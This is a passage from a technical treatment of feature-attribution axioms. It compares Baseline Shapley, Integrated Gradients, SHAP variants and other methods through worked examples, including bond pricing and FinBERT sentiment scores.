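IG attributions can also fail to show the shape of a model with IME. An example is f = g(x₁)·x₂ for non-negative features, where g(x₁) is x₁²/2 for x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ − 1/2 for x₁ > 1. The slope of g rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, IG₁ is x₁²/3 for x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/2 − 1/(6x₁) for x₁ > 1.

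| x₁ | IG₁ | IG₁ per unit | Increase in IG₁ | Increase in BShap₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.458 | 0.583 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.444 | 0.481 | 0.528 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.490 | 0.514 | 0.50 |

The per-unit attribution rises throughout, so IG satisfies the IME axiom, and the total also rises, as the theorem guarantees. But the increases in the total get smaller after x₁ = 2. Someone comparing the explanations for successive values of x₁ would conclude that its effect had begun to weaken, although the model's slope never falls in any context. BShap's increases level off at 0.5, as the model's do.

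The formula for dIGᵢ/dxᵢ explains the difference. When x₁ is a little above 1, much of the path lies in the curved part of g, where the second-derivative term adds to the growth of the attribution. As x₁ increases, the curved part takes up a smaller share of the path, so the extra growth fades.

### A bond whose interest-rate attribution turns back

The bond from the BShap proof, P·e^(−rT), illustrates this. The only features are now the interest rate r and the amount P, T is fixed, and the baseline is (0, 0), a bond that pays nothing at an interest rate of zero. If raising a feature lowers the output, DIM requires that raising it never increases its attribution.

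Only the product of r and T matters, so write u = rT. With two features instead of three, the only context that contributes to BShap_r has weight 1/2, which gives

BShap_r = P(e⁻ᵘ − 1) / 2.

For IG, the slope in r is −T·P·e^(−rT). At a fraction t of the way along the path, both the amount and the rate have reached a fraction t of their final values, so the slope is −T·tP·e^(−ut). Multiplying by r and integrating gives the formula that Chen and Gao print:

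IG_r = −P·u ∫₀¹ t·e^(−ut) dt = P( e⁻ᵘ + e⁻ᵘ/u − 1/u ).

For a bond that pays P = 1, the values are:

| u = rT | Price | BShap_r | IG_r | BShap_r / u | IG_r / u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | −0.197 | −0.180 | −0.393 | −0.361 |
| 1 | 0.368 | −0.316 | −0.264 | −0.316 | −0.264 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −0.432 | −0.297 | −0.216 | −0.148 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.497 | −0.192 | −0.099 | −0.038 |

The last two columns confirm the RDME axiom for both methods. They show the attribution divided by u, which is the per-unit attribution divided by the constant T, and both columns rise towards zero. For IG, this also follows from the integral, since e^(−ut) gets smaller at every t as u grows.

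At low rates, the two methods give similar total attributions, both close to −u/2. As u grows, BShap_r keeps falling towards −0.5. IG_r falls only to about −0.298, at u ≈ 1.79, where eᵘ = 1 + u + u², and then rises back towards zero roughly like −1/u. At u = 5, interest has removed over 99% of the bond's value, yet IG_r is smaller in magnitude than it was at u = 1.

The path explains this result. The factor t·e^(−ut) is largest at t = 1/u, so for u = 5 the price is most sensitive to the rate a fifth of the way along, when the bond has only a fifth of its final amount. By the time the amount is large, the rate is so high that further increases hardly change the price. IG's path never combines the full amount with a low rate, where a rise in the rate would lower the price most.

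Applied to −f, which increases with r, the weaker condition requires r·P·T²·e^(−rT) ≤ P·T·e^(−rT), or u ≤ 1. So it guarantees DIM up to u = 1, though the attribution does not start to shrink until u reaches 1.79.

Chen and Gao say the violation could happen to long-term bonds at very high interest rates, and mention the inflation of the 1980s. For a ten-year bond, the turn does come at a rate of almost 18%, but for a thirty-year bond it comes at 6%, an ordinary rate in the 1990s. If T were a third feature, also with a baseline of zero, the formula for IG_r would change, and the turn would come at u ≈ 2.28.

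The failure also depends on using a bond that pays nothing as the baseline. To measure how interest has affected a particular bond's price, one can instead use the same bond at an interest rate of zero as the baseline. The amount P then stays fixed along the path, both methods attribute P(e⁻ᵘ − 1) to the interest rate, and the attribution falls steadily as the rate rises.

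## Which other methods satisfy the axioms

The DME and IME proofs for BShap and IG differ in detail, but both compare the model's slope at two values of a feature in the same context. Many other methods allow the same comparison, and a single argument covers all of them.

### One argument for a whole class of methods

Path methods also exist for continuous features, which move from baseline to explicand along some route. Each feature still gets the output changes that its own movement causes. Let a be the baseline value of feature i, and let s(t) be the fraction of its distance that the feature has covered at time t. Its value is then a + s(t)(xᵢ − a). Let z(t) be the context at that time. The attribution is

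Aᵢ = (xᵢ − a) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(a + s(t)(xᵢ − a), z(t)) · s′(t) dt.

Suppose s(t) rises from 0 to 1 without falling, and neither s(t) nor z(t) depends on xᵢ. Dividing by xᵢ − a then leaves a weighted average of slopes, because the weights s′(t) are non-negative and integrate to 1.

If xᵢ increases from b to c, both above the baseline, the average uses the same contexts and weights, but the feature's value is higher, or unchanged where s(t) = 0. Under DME, none of the slopes can rise, so the per-unit attribution cannot rise. Under IME or RDME, none of the slopes can fall, so the per-unit attribution cannot fall. AIM also holds, because an average of non-negative slopes is non-negative. Averaging the attributions from several such paths preserves all these properties if the path weights do not depend on xᵢ.

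For IG, s(t) = t. For BShap, each ordering of the features gives a path on which s(t) stays at 0 until the feature's turn, rises to 1 while the context stays fixed, and then remains at 1.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) defines a class of methods that meets these conditions. An affine path method takes a path through the unit cube from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) along which no coordinate decreases, and stretches it to fit each baseline and explicand. At any point on the path, the fraction of the way a feature has moved from its baseline value to its explicand value is therefore the same whatever the explicand value is. The class also includes weighted averages of affine path methods. All of these methods satisfy AIM and the DME, IME and RDME axioms.

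Many methods satisfy these axioms, so the axioms cannot single out BShap or IG. For example, a path method could move the first of two features a fraction t of the way from its baseline to its input value by time t, and the second a fraction t². For f = x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, this method attributes a third of the output to the first feature and two thirds to the second.

Chen and Gao's theorem that IG satisfies DIM for models with IME also extends to the whole class, because its proof uses only the average slopes. Sun and Sundararajan had already noted that every scale-invariant path method is demand monotone for convex functions. They credit Redekop with noticing this for Aumann–Shapley, the method from which IG derives.

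### Between BShap and IG

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) proposes a method that has BShap and IG as its two extremes. The method puts the features in a random order, divides them into groups of m, and moves the groups one after another from the baseline to the input. Features within a group move together along a straight line. The attribution is the average over all orders. The method is BShap when m = 1 and IG when all the features are in one group.

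The new method is meant to make BShap practical for images, where every pixel is a feature. On a large image classifier, a sampled version of BShap took about 6,064 seconds per random order, while the new method with eight groups took 0.28 seconds. On small images, the new method's results came very close to BShap's.

Schut and colleagues prove that their method satisfies eight axioms, including completeness and linearity, but do not consider DME or IME. Both follow from the path argument. In any given order of the groups, each feature stays fixed until its group's turn, then moves at a constant rate to its final value and stays there. Group membership does not depend on feature values, so the method is an affine path method.

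DIM fails once a group contains two features. Take min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, add a third feature that doesn't affect the output, and let m = 2. In a third of the orders, the first two features move together, and x₁'s attribution is the same as under IG. In another third, x₁ moves before x₂ and its attribution is zero. In the rest, x₁ moves last and its attribution is the whole output. As x₁ rises past 3, its average attribution therefore drops from about (3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2 to about (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1.

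In practice, Schut and colleagues sample orders and points along the lines. The sampled attributions may not add up to the change in output. But they satisfy the DME and IME axioms exactly if the two explicands share the same random draws, because each draw then gives two slopes to compare in the same context. If each explicand has its own draws, sampling noise can cause violations of the axioms.

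The argument does not cover paths that adapt to the input. Guided Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in Schut and colleagues' comparison, first moves the features with the lowest partial derivatives. Changing xᵢ can change those derivatives, and therefore the path of every other feature. In Blur IG, the path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one, so changing one pixel alters its neighbours along the path. These methods might still satisfy the axioms for some models, but that would need a separate proof.

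### DIM and DME are independent

IG satisfies DME but not DIM, while serial cost sharing satisfies DIM but not DME. Moulin and Shenker proposed serial cost sharing for n users of a single good in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). The user with the smallest demand, q₁, pays 1/n of what it would cost to give everyone q₁. The remaining users equally share the extra cost of raising each of their amounts to the second-smallest demand, and so on.

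Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, describes Friedman and Moulin's extension to different goods. All demands start at zero and grow at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its final value. Users pay for the cost increases that their own demand causes along this path. With two features and a zero baseline, x₂ has the value min(u, x₂) when the first feature reaches u, so

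A₁ = ∫₀^{x₁} (∂f/∂x₁)(u, min(u, x₂)) du.

Raising x₁ extends the integral without changing the existing part. If the slope is never negative, A₁ cannot fall, which proves DIM.

For f = x₁·x₂ with x₁ ≤ x₂, the integral is x₁²/2. The model is linear in x₁, so it has both DME and IME, and the two axioms together require a constant per-unit attribution. Here are the values for x₂ = 4:

| x₁ | Output | Serial A₁ | Serial A₁ per unit | BShap₁ per unit |
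|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The serial method's per-unit attribution rises, which violates DME. The method also violates IME. For f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, with features between 0 and 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, the per-unit attribution is 1 − x₁/2, which falls as x₁ grows even though the model is again linear in x₁.

The path argument fails here because the context depends on x₁. When the first feature is halfway to its final value, the second is at x₁/2, so increasing x₁ also increases the second feature's value at that point. Sun and Sundararajan show that for multilinear functions, which are linear in each variable separately, every path method gives the same attributions as some weighted average over orders, but the weights may depend on the baseline and explicand. For x₁·x₂, serial cost sharing is equivalent to letting x₂ move first with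 probability x₁/(2x₂), which also depends on x₁. BShap fixes this probability at 1/2.

Serial cost sharing also depends on units, which makes it a poor choice for models whose features measure different things. For the model x₁·x₂ with x₁ = 1 cm and x₂ = 2, the first feature's attribution is 0.5 out of 2. If the length is in millimetres, x₁ = 10, the same model is x₁·x₂/10, and the attribution becomes 1.8.

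A cost-sharing method that satisfies additivity, dummy and DIM can violate DME only if it depends on units. Friedman and Moulin found that the random order values are the only cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity, dummy, DIM and scale invariance. These values are affine path methods, so they also satisfy DME and IME.

The alternative is to give up additivity. Koster studies the Moulin–Shenker rule, which adjusts the speeds along the path so that all users whose demand is not yet fully met pay at the same rate. The rule is scale invariant and satisfies DIM. For the cost x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ with x₁ ≤ x₂, the first user pays half the cost of (x₁, x₁), which is x₁ + x₁²/2. The payment per unit, 1 + x₁/2, rises with x₁ although the cost is linear in x₁, so this rule also violates DME.

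Truchon and Téjédo (2002), in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*, report that one version of the serial rule does not satisfy DIM. This version applies when users each want several goods, and it scales each user's demands up and down in proportion.

### Gradients

A cheaper alternative to IG uses the gradient at the explicand alone:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x).

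This method's per-unit attribution is the model's slope at the explicand. Raising xᵢ leaves the context unchanged, so the premises of the DME, IME and RDME axioms directly imply that the method satisfies them. It also satisfies AIM.

It does not satisfy completeness. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount, the price and the exchange rate. The table compares the method's attributions with those of BShap and IG, which agree for this model:

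| Variable | Change | Gradient × difference | BShap and IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 to 5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Price | 1 to 12 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 1 to 1.5 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | 4 to 90 | 130.5 | 86 |

Spending rose by 86, so the gradient method's attributions add up to one and a half times the actual increase. Sun and Sundararajan prove that BShap and IG give the same attributions only when the function is the sum of a multilinear function, such as this product, and a separate function of each variable.

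The gradient method also violates DIM, even for models with one feature. For f = 1 − e⁻ˣ with a zero baseline, the attribution is x·e⁻ˣ. As x goes from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.63 to 0.95 while the attribution falls from 0.37 to 0.15, which completeness would rule out.

Some early work on image classifiers used the gradient as the attribution, without multiplying it by the distance from the baseline. This method violates IME even for a linear model. For f = 2x with a zero baseline, the gradient is always 2, so the attribution per unit of distance is 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2. The gradient is already a rate per unit, so dividing it by the distance makes a constant effect look like a diminishing one. For the same reason, the gradient satisfies DME, since a falling slope divided by a growing distance must fall. It violates DIM whenever the slope decreases.

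### Why the axioms need completeness

A method that gives every feature an attribution of zero, whatever the model, satisfies AIM, DIM, DME, IME and RDME, because these axioms require only weak inequalities, which hold when both sides are zero. It also satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, so completeness is the only one of the four basic axioms that rules it out.

The zero method is an extreme case of a general weakness in these axioms. The marginal-effect axioms compare attributions only with each other, and AIM compares them only with zero, so no axiom compares them with the model's output. Multiplying every BShap attribution by one half, or by a thousand, therefore gives a method that also satisfies the axioms.

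Occlusion, a method used in practice, also satisfies AIM, DIM, DME and IME, but its attributions need not sum to the change in output. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others at their explicand values and records how much the output changes. BShap averages such changes over many contexts and occlusion uses only one, so the BShap proofs of the four axioms apply to occlusion unchanged. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion gives every feature an attribution of 1, for a total of 3, although the output is 1. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with the same baseline, it gives both features zero, because either one is enough to keep the output at 1.

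*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* proves that occlusion, IG and the gradient times the input all equal the Shapley value for a linear model with a zero baseline, so a test on such a model could not distinguish these methods.

 The same 2019 paper adds DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through a network layer by layer, to this list.

For a one-feature model, completeness fixes the attribution entirely, and the other axioms then hold automatically. With several features, completeness fixes only the total. The other axioms restrict how a method may divide that total, but they still leave a lot of freedom. For example, only symmetry rules out a method that always switches the features on in the same order. This method satisfies completeness and all the axioms in this section, yet in the running example it gives the whole output to whichever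 feature comes second.

### SHAP with a background dataset

BShap needs a baseline, and often no single input is an obvious choice. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a dataset instead and averages the model's output over possible values of the absent features. There are two common ways to do this. Marginal SHAP draws the absent values from the data regardless of the present features, while conditional SHAP draws them from cases that match the present features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent.

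Marginal SHAP equals the average of the BShap attributions computed with each row of the dataset as the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this average inherits linearity, dummy and demand monotonicity. It also inherits the curvature of the BShap attributions, because averaging preserves concavity and convexity.

The per-unit axioms no longer apply unchanged, because there is no single distance to divide by. Chen and Guo's successive-step version avoids this problem.

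AIM holds if the explicand's value for the feature is at or above the feature's value in every row, but being above the average is not enough. Take f = x² with two rows, x = 0 and x = 10. The average output is 50, so the explicand x = 6 gets an attribution of 36 − 50 = −14, even though f increases with x over this range and 6 is above the average of 5.

### Conditional SHAP changes the context

All the axioms' premises describe what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In conditional SHAP, changing a feature also changes the likely values of the absent features. Take

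f = x₁ − 4x₂,

where both features follow a standard normal distribution and their correlation is 0.9. Given x₁, the expected value of x₂ is 0.9x₁, and vice versa. The average outputs are therefore:

- with neither feature known, 0
- with only x₁ known, x₁ − 3.6x₁ = −2.6x₁
- with only x₂ known, 0.9x₂ − 4x₂ = −3.1x₂
- with both known, x₁ − 4x₂.

The Shapley formula gives

A₁ = ½(−2.6x₁) + ½(x₁ − 4x₂ + 3.1x₂) = −0.8x₁ − 0.45x₂.

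The model's output increases with x₁, but the attribution of x₁ decreases, which violates DIM. At (1, 0) the attribution is −0.8 even though x₁ is above its mean, so the sign is also wrong. Marginal SHAP gives attributions of x₁ for the first feature and −4x₂ for the second. When the features of a linear model are independent, each attribution depends only on how far that feature is from its mean (*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, 2026).

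Conditional SHAP can also get the curvature wrong. With the same distribution and f = x₁ − x₂², the attribution of x₁ is

A₁ = x₁ − 0.405x₁² + 0.405 − 0.45x₂.

The model is linear in x₁, but the attribution bends downwards and starts to fall at about x₁ = 1.23. The bend comes from x₂, which x₁ helps to predict.

None of this contradicts Shapley's theorem. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the axioms hold for the value function v(S) and not for the model f, where v(S) is the average output when the features in S are known. A feature that the model ignores can still change v(S) by carrying information about another feature.

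Sundararajan and Najmi found such effects in small examples and in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while BShap gave them zero. They also found that if none of the explicand's values occurs elsewhere in the data, matching leaves only the explicand, and all features get equal attributions for any model.

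Their example for demand monotonicity is f = 100x + y, with three equally likely data points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula gives y an attribution of about 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), so raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 but lowers the attribution of y by about 24. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y signals a high output.

For a fixed set of features and a fixed distribution, conditional SHAP is linear, because conditional expectations are. Sundararajan and Najmi also say that it violates linearity, but in their example they add f₁ = y² and f₂ = x and compute the attributions for each as if it had only one feature. If both models keep both features, y gets 11.25 under f₁ and 2 under f₂, and the sum, 13.25, equals its attribution under f₁ + f₂. The example shows instead that including a feature that the model ignores changes the other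 feature's attribution.

When path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree models, reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two trees that compute the same function but for which this algorithm ranks the features differently. Marginal SHAP gives the same attributions for both trees.

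The choice of tree can also decide whether DIM holds. Take f = 100x + y again, with x and y equal to 0 or 1. Let (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 40% of the data, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) 10% each. With x = 1, the attributions of y are:

| Method | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree that splits on y first | 14.5 | −14.5 |
| TreeSHAP, tree that splits on x first | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Marginal SHAP | −0.5 | 0.5 |

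Conditional SHAP still has uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) observes that it spreads credit among correlated features, which can reveal hidden dependencies, whereas marginal SHAP describes the model's functional form. In the example with normal features, a high x₁ suggests a low output because x₂ is probably high too. But conditional SHAP can give the wrong sign for the model's response to a feature, which matters when checking that a credit model treats late payments as expected.

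### The methods compared

The table assumes that the feature is at or above its baseline value. RDME has no column because all these methods are linear, so each one satisfies RDME exactly when it satisfies DME. For the two kinds of SHAP, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

| Method | Completeness | AIM | DIM | DME | IME |
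|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BShap and other random order values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, groups of two or more | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serial cost sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient × difference | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient alone | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
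| Always zero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal SHAP | Yes | If above every baseline | Yes | As concavity | As convexity |
| Conditional SHAP | Yes | No | No | No | No |

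## Words and other inputs without a numerical scale

The DME and IME axioms in their per-unit form divide a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline value. If the feature is a word, this distance doesn't exist, because "stable" can't be subtracted from "strong". Derivatives don't work either, because they measure the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and a word can't change by a tiny amount. Genetic data can raise the same difficulty. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes its inputs as a finite, discrete set with no smooth structure.

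Chen and Guo therefore compare the model's outputs instead of measuring the feature. In their setting, a model f scores a text, and each feature is a word or phrase that could have been different. They describe the possible words as partially ordered, meaning only some pairs have an order. For example, "strong" is clearly more positive than "weak", but "strong" and "solid" have no obvious order.

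The formal axioms do not need a dictionary of tone. They rank one word above another if it gives at least as high an output in every context, that is, whatever the rest of the text says. If the model scores "strong" higher in some contexts and "solid" higher in others, the axioms do not apply to that pair. The monotonicity axioms become:

- AIM: if the explicand's word gives at least as high an output as the baseline word in every context, its attribution is not negative.
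- DIM: if one word gives at least as high an output as another in every context, putting it in the other's place never lowers the feature's attribution.

### Three levels instead of a distance

To express a diminishing effect, Chen and Guo use three possible values of feature i. Call them a, m and h, where a is the baseline value, m is a middle level and h is a high level. Both axioms require that in every context z

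f(h, z) ≥ f(m, z) ≥ f(a, z).

They also require a condition on the second difference,

f(a, z) − 2f(m, z) + f(h, z),

which is the step from m to h minus the step from a to m. Write Aᵢ(h) for the attribution of feature i when its explicand value is h and the rest of the explicand stays the same. The difference form of the axioms is:

- DME axiom: if the second difference is zero or negative in every context, then 0 ≤ Aᵢ(h) − Aᵢ(m) ≤ Aᵢ(m) − Aᵢ(a).
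- IME axiom: if the second difference is zero or positive in every context, then 0 ≤ Aᵢ(m) − Aᵢ(a) ≤ Aᵢ(h) − Aᵢ(m).

As before, reversing the sign of the output covers words that lower the score.

### The proof for BShap

Let z_S and w_S be the context and the weight of a set S, as in the per-unit proof. The output with feature i at its baseline value cancels when we subtract one attribution from another, so

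BShapᵢ(h) − BShapᵢ(m) = Σ w_S · [ f(h, z_S) − f(m, z_S) ],

BShapᵢ(m) − BShapᵢ(a) = Σ w_S · [ f(m, z_S) − f(a, z_S) ].

Under the DME premise, each bracket in the upper sum is at least zero and at most the bracket for the same S in the lower sum. The weights are positive and identical in both sums, so the sums satisfy the same inequalities, which proves the axiom. For IME, each bracket in the upper sum is at least as large as its counterpart in the lower sum, and the same argument applies.

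This proof does not need the mean value theorem, because its premise and conclusion both concern steps between the same three values. The per-unit proof needed the theorem to connect a premise about slopes with a conclusion about chords.

The proof also works if a is not the baseline value. So if a model's output rises by less with each step along a longer chain of words, such as "adequate", "stable", "strong" and "outstanding", the BShap attributions also rise by less with each step. The axiom covers only sets of three levels that start at the baseline.

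### Comparing the two forms on numbers

For numerical features we can use either form. Take a feature with a baseline of 0 and compare the levels 0, 1 and 2. If a feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution, as it does under BShap and IG, the difference form of DME becomes

Aᵢ(1) ≤ Aᵢ(2) ≤ 2Aᵢ(1).

The upper limit is equivalent to Aᵢ(2)/2 ≤ Aᵢ(1), which is the per-unit axiom for a doubled distance. The lower limit is DIM. So when the levels are equally spaced, the difference form combines DIM with a special case of the per-unit form.

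IG violates DIM, so it also fails the difference form of DME. The running example, x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), shows this with x₂ = 1:

| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| BShap₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| IG₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.222 |

IG₁ changes by 0.25 and then by −0.028, but the axiom does not allow a negative step. Chen and Gao are right that IG preserves DME in the per-unit form, but this does not hold under the later definition with the same name.

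In another respect, the difference form is weaker than the per-unit axiom. Suppose a method attributes 1 to one late payment, 1.2 to two late payments and 2 to three. These numbers satisfy the difference form's inequalities for any two of the three levels together with the baseline. But the per-unit attributions are 1, 0.6 and 0.67, and the rise from 0.6 to 0.67 violates the per-unit axiom.

The two forms agree more closely for increasing effects. With levels 0, 1 and 2, the difference form of IME requires Aᵢ(1) ≥ 0, which is AIM, and Aᵢ(2) ≥ 2Aᵢ(1), which is the per-unit axiom for a doubled distance. IG satisfies both conditions for any model with IME throughout the range.

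IG can still violate the axiom if the premise is checked only at the three levels. Let f = g(x₁)·x₂, where g(x₁) is x₁² up to x₁ = 1 and x₁ above that. At 0, 1 and 2, g equals 0, 1 and 2, so the output rises in equal steps in every context and the premise of the difference form holds. With x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, IG₁ is 0.667 at x₁ = 1 and 1.083 at x₁ = 2, so its steps shrink from 0.667 to 0.417, which violates the axiom. BShap₁ is 0.5 and 1 at the same points, so its steps are equal. IG differs because it depends on how g behaves between the levels. If x₁ is a count, that part of g describes cases that cannot occur, such as half a late payment. Chen mentions this limitation of IG, noting that features such as the number of defaults are naturally discrete.

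Unequal gaps between levels cause a problem for every method. For f = x and the levels 0, 1 and 3, the output rises by 1 and then 2, so the model counts as having an increasing effect. With the levels 0, 2 and 3, it rises by 2 and then 1, so the same model counts as having a diminishing effect. Even log(1 + x), which is concave, counts as having an increasing effect at the levels 0, 1 and 4, where the rises are 0.69 and 0.92. BShap satisfies the axiom in all these cases, because its attributions follow the changes in the model's output however wide the gaps are. But a reader who takes "increasing" to mean that each further unit matters more would be wrong, since each further unit adds the same amount under x and less under log(1 + x).

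We can space numerical levels equally or divide each step by its width, but we can't do either with words. The second difference is zero or negative exactly when the middle word's score is at least the average of the other two scores, so whether words show a "diminishing effect" depends on which word someone chose as the middle one.

### "Stable" and "strong" earnings

Chen and Guo illustrate the axioms with FinBERT, a language model trained to classify the tone of financial text. FinBERT outputs the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative, and Chen and Guo subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get a score between −1 and 1.

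The explicand is "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter", and the baseline is "The company reported financial statement for this year". The three features are the adjective, which is absent from the baseline, the noun phrase and the period. The baseline sentence scores −0.04. Chen and Guo calculate BShap for the explicand and again with "stable" in place of "strong":

| Adjective | Score | Attribution of adjective | Of "earnings" | Of "for this quarter" |
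|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| stable | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Going from no adjective to "stable" adds 0.57 to the adjective's attribution, and going from "stable" to "strong" adds another 0.38. (Chen and Guo give 0.37 because they print the attribution of "strong" as 0.94 in this calculation.) They interpret the smaller second increase as a diminishing marginal effect (DME). "Stable" is already very positive, so "strong" adds less, and they say the DME axiom ensures that the attributions preserve this property.

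The result depends on the choice of "stable", whose attribution of 0.57 is more than half of 0.95. A milder adjective with an attribution of 0.3 would give steps of 0.3 and 0.65, and the same model would seem to have an increasing effect.

The axiom also assumes that the score rises in shrinking steps in every context, which Chen and Guo do not report checking. The attributions give only a weighted average of the second differences in four contexts, which by the BShap formula is 0.95 − 2 · 0.57 = −0.19. This average can be negative even if some of the four differences are not.

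The published numbers suggest that they are not. Let D₁ to D₄ be the increases in the score when "strong" replaces "stable" in each context:

| Context | Weight | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| financial statement, this year | 1/3 | D₁ |
| earnings, this year | 1/6 | D₂ |
| financial statement, this quarter | 1/6 | D₃ |
| earnings, this quarter | 1/3 | D₄ |

Replacing "stable" with "strong" raises the adjective's attribution by 0.38 and lowers that of "earnings" by 0.29. In terms of the four increases, this means

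D₁/3 + D₂/6 + D₃/6 + D₄/3 = 0.38,

(D₂ − D₁)/6 + (D₄ − D₃)/3 = −0.29.

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives (D₁ + D₃)/2 = 0.67. So when the noun phrase is "financial statement", changing "stable" to "strong" adds 0.67 to the score on average. In the full sentence about earnings, the same change adds only 0.94 − 0.87 = 0.07.

If FinBERT had DME for these words, adding "stable" to a "financial statement" sentence would have to raise the score by at least as much as changing "stable" to "strong". The total rise from no adjective to "strong" would then average at least 1.34. Since no score exceeds 1, the two sentences without an adjective would have to average −0.34 or lower. One of them is the baseline, which scores −0.04, so the other, "The company reported financial statement for this quarter", would have to score about −0.6 or lower. That is very unlikely for a neutral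 sentence that differs from the baseline only in the word "quarter", so FinBERT almost certainly does not have DME for these words.

Chen and Guo remark that "stable" is vague and that without "earnings" the tone tends toward neutral. If so, "stable" adds little to "financial statement" and "strong" adds a lot, so the marginal effect is increasing. The attributions look diminishing because BShap averages this effect with the effects in contexts that include "earnings". They are correct BShap attributions, but the DME axiom does not explain their pattern.

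### Testing the premise with twelve calls

This proof, like the earlier ones for BShap, uses only the 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts that mix explicand and baseline values, so there is no need to check every context the language allows, which would be impossible. The test requires the model's output for a, m and h in each of these contexts, so it takes 3 · 2ⁿ⁻¹ model calls, or 3 · 4 = 12 for the FinBERT example.

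Anyone who has calculated both sets of attributions can test the premise by comparing outputs they already have. Calculating BShap takes eight outputs for the sentence with "strong" and eight for the sentence with "stable". The two calculations share the four outputs without an adjective, so together they use 12 different outputs.

Chen and Guo give a smaller example, in which a model classifies a company by industry. The probability of "technology" is 0.24 for "The company is a leading marketplace". It is 0.82 with "AI" added before "marketplace", 0.05 with "lending" and 0.56 with "AI lending". "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it. The premise of AIM holds in both contexts that BShap uses, and BShap's attribution of 0.55 to "AI" is close to both effects.

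The test shows whether a pattern holds in each of these contexts or only on average. When it succeeds, it does not predict anything new about the attributions, since the test and the attributions use the same outputs. *llmSHAP* (2025) similarly describes the premise of the symmetry axiom for language models as an empirical observation about the evaluated coalitions. If a model's answers vary from call to call, as ChatGPT's do, the test also needs repeated calls.

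A successful test would not show that "strong" has a diminishing effect in financial text generally, or even that its effect is always positive, since "strong earnings" are good news but "strong headwinds" are bad news. Models can also respond unexpectedly to words whose tone is clear. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) added clearly positive phrases to tweets about airlines, the scores from two commercial sentiment services fell considerably in 12.6% and 12.4% of cases.

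### Why Chen and Guo do not use IG

A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The output is differentiable with respect to these numbers, so one can calculate IG for each number and add up the results for each word. Chen and Guo decide against this because IG assumes continuous inputs, which text does not naturally provide, and because embeddings may not preserve the relationships between words, so the attributions could violate the axioms.

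A small example shows how a violation can happen. Suppose each embedding is a single number. Let u be 0 for no adjective and 1 for "strong", and let v be 0 for "financial statement" and 1 for "earnings". The model is

f = u − 12u·v(1 − v).

For real words, v is 0 or 1 and the last term disappears, so "strong" always adds exactly 1. With baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), BShap attributes 1 to it. On IG's path both numbers equal t, and the attribution is

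∫₀¹ [ 1 − 12t(1 − t) ] dt = 1 − 2 = −1.

IG gives a negative attribution to a word that raises the score in every real context, so it violates AIM for words. The earlier proof that IG satisfies AIM does not cover this case, because it assumes that the output never falls as u rises, whatever the value of v. Here the output does fall when v = 1/2, an embedding that no word has.

Embeddings may preserve more than Chen and Guo fear. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, successfully ranked adjectives by intensity using the internal representations of BERT, the language model on which FinBERT is based. But the embeddings in the example are already in the right order, and the failure comes from the points between them, so ranking words correctly does not prevent it.

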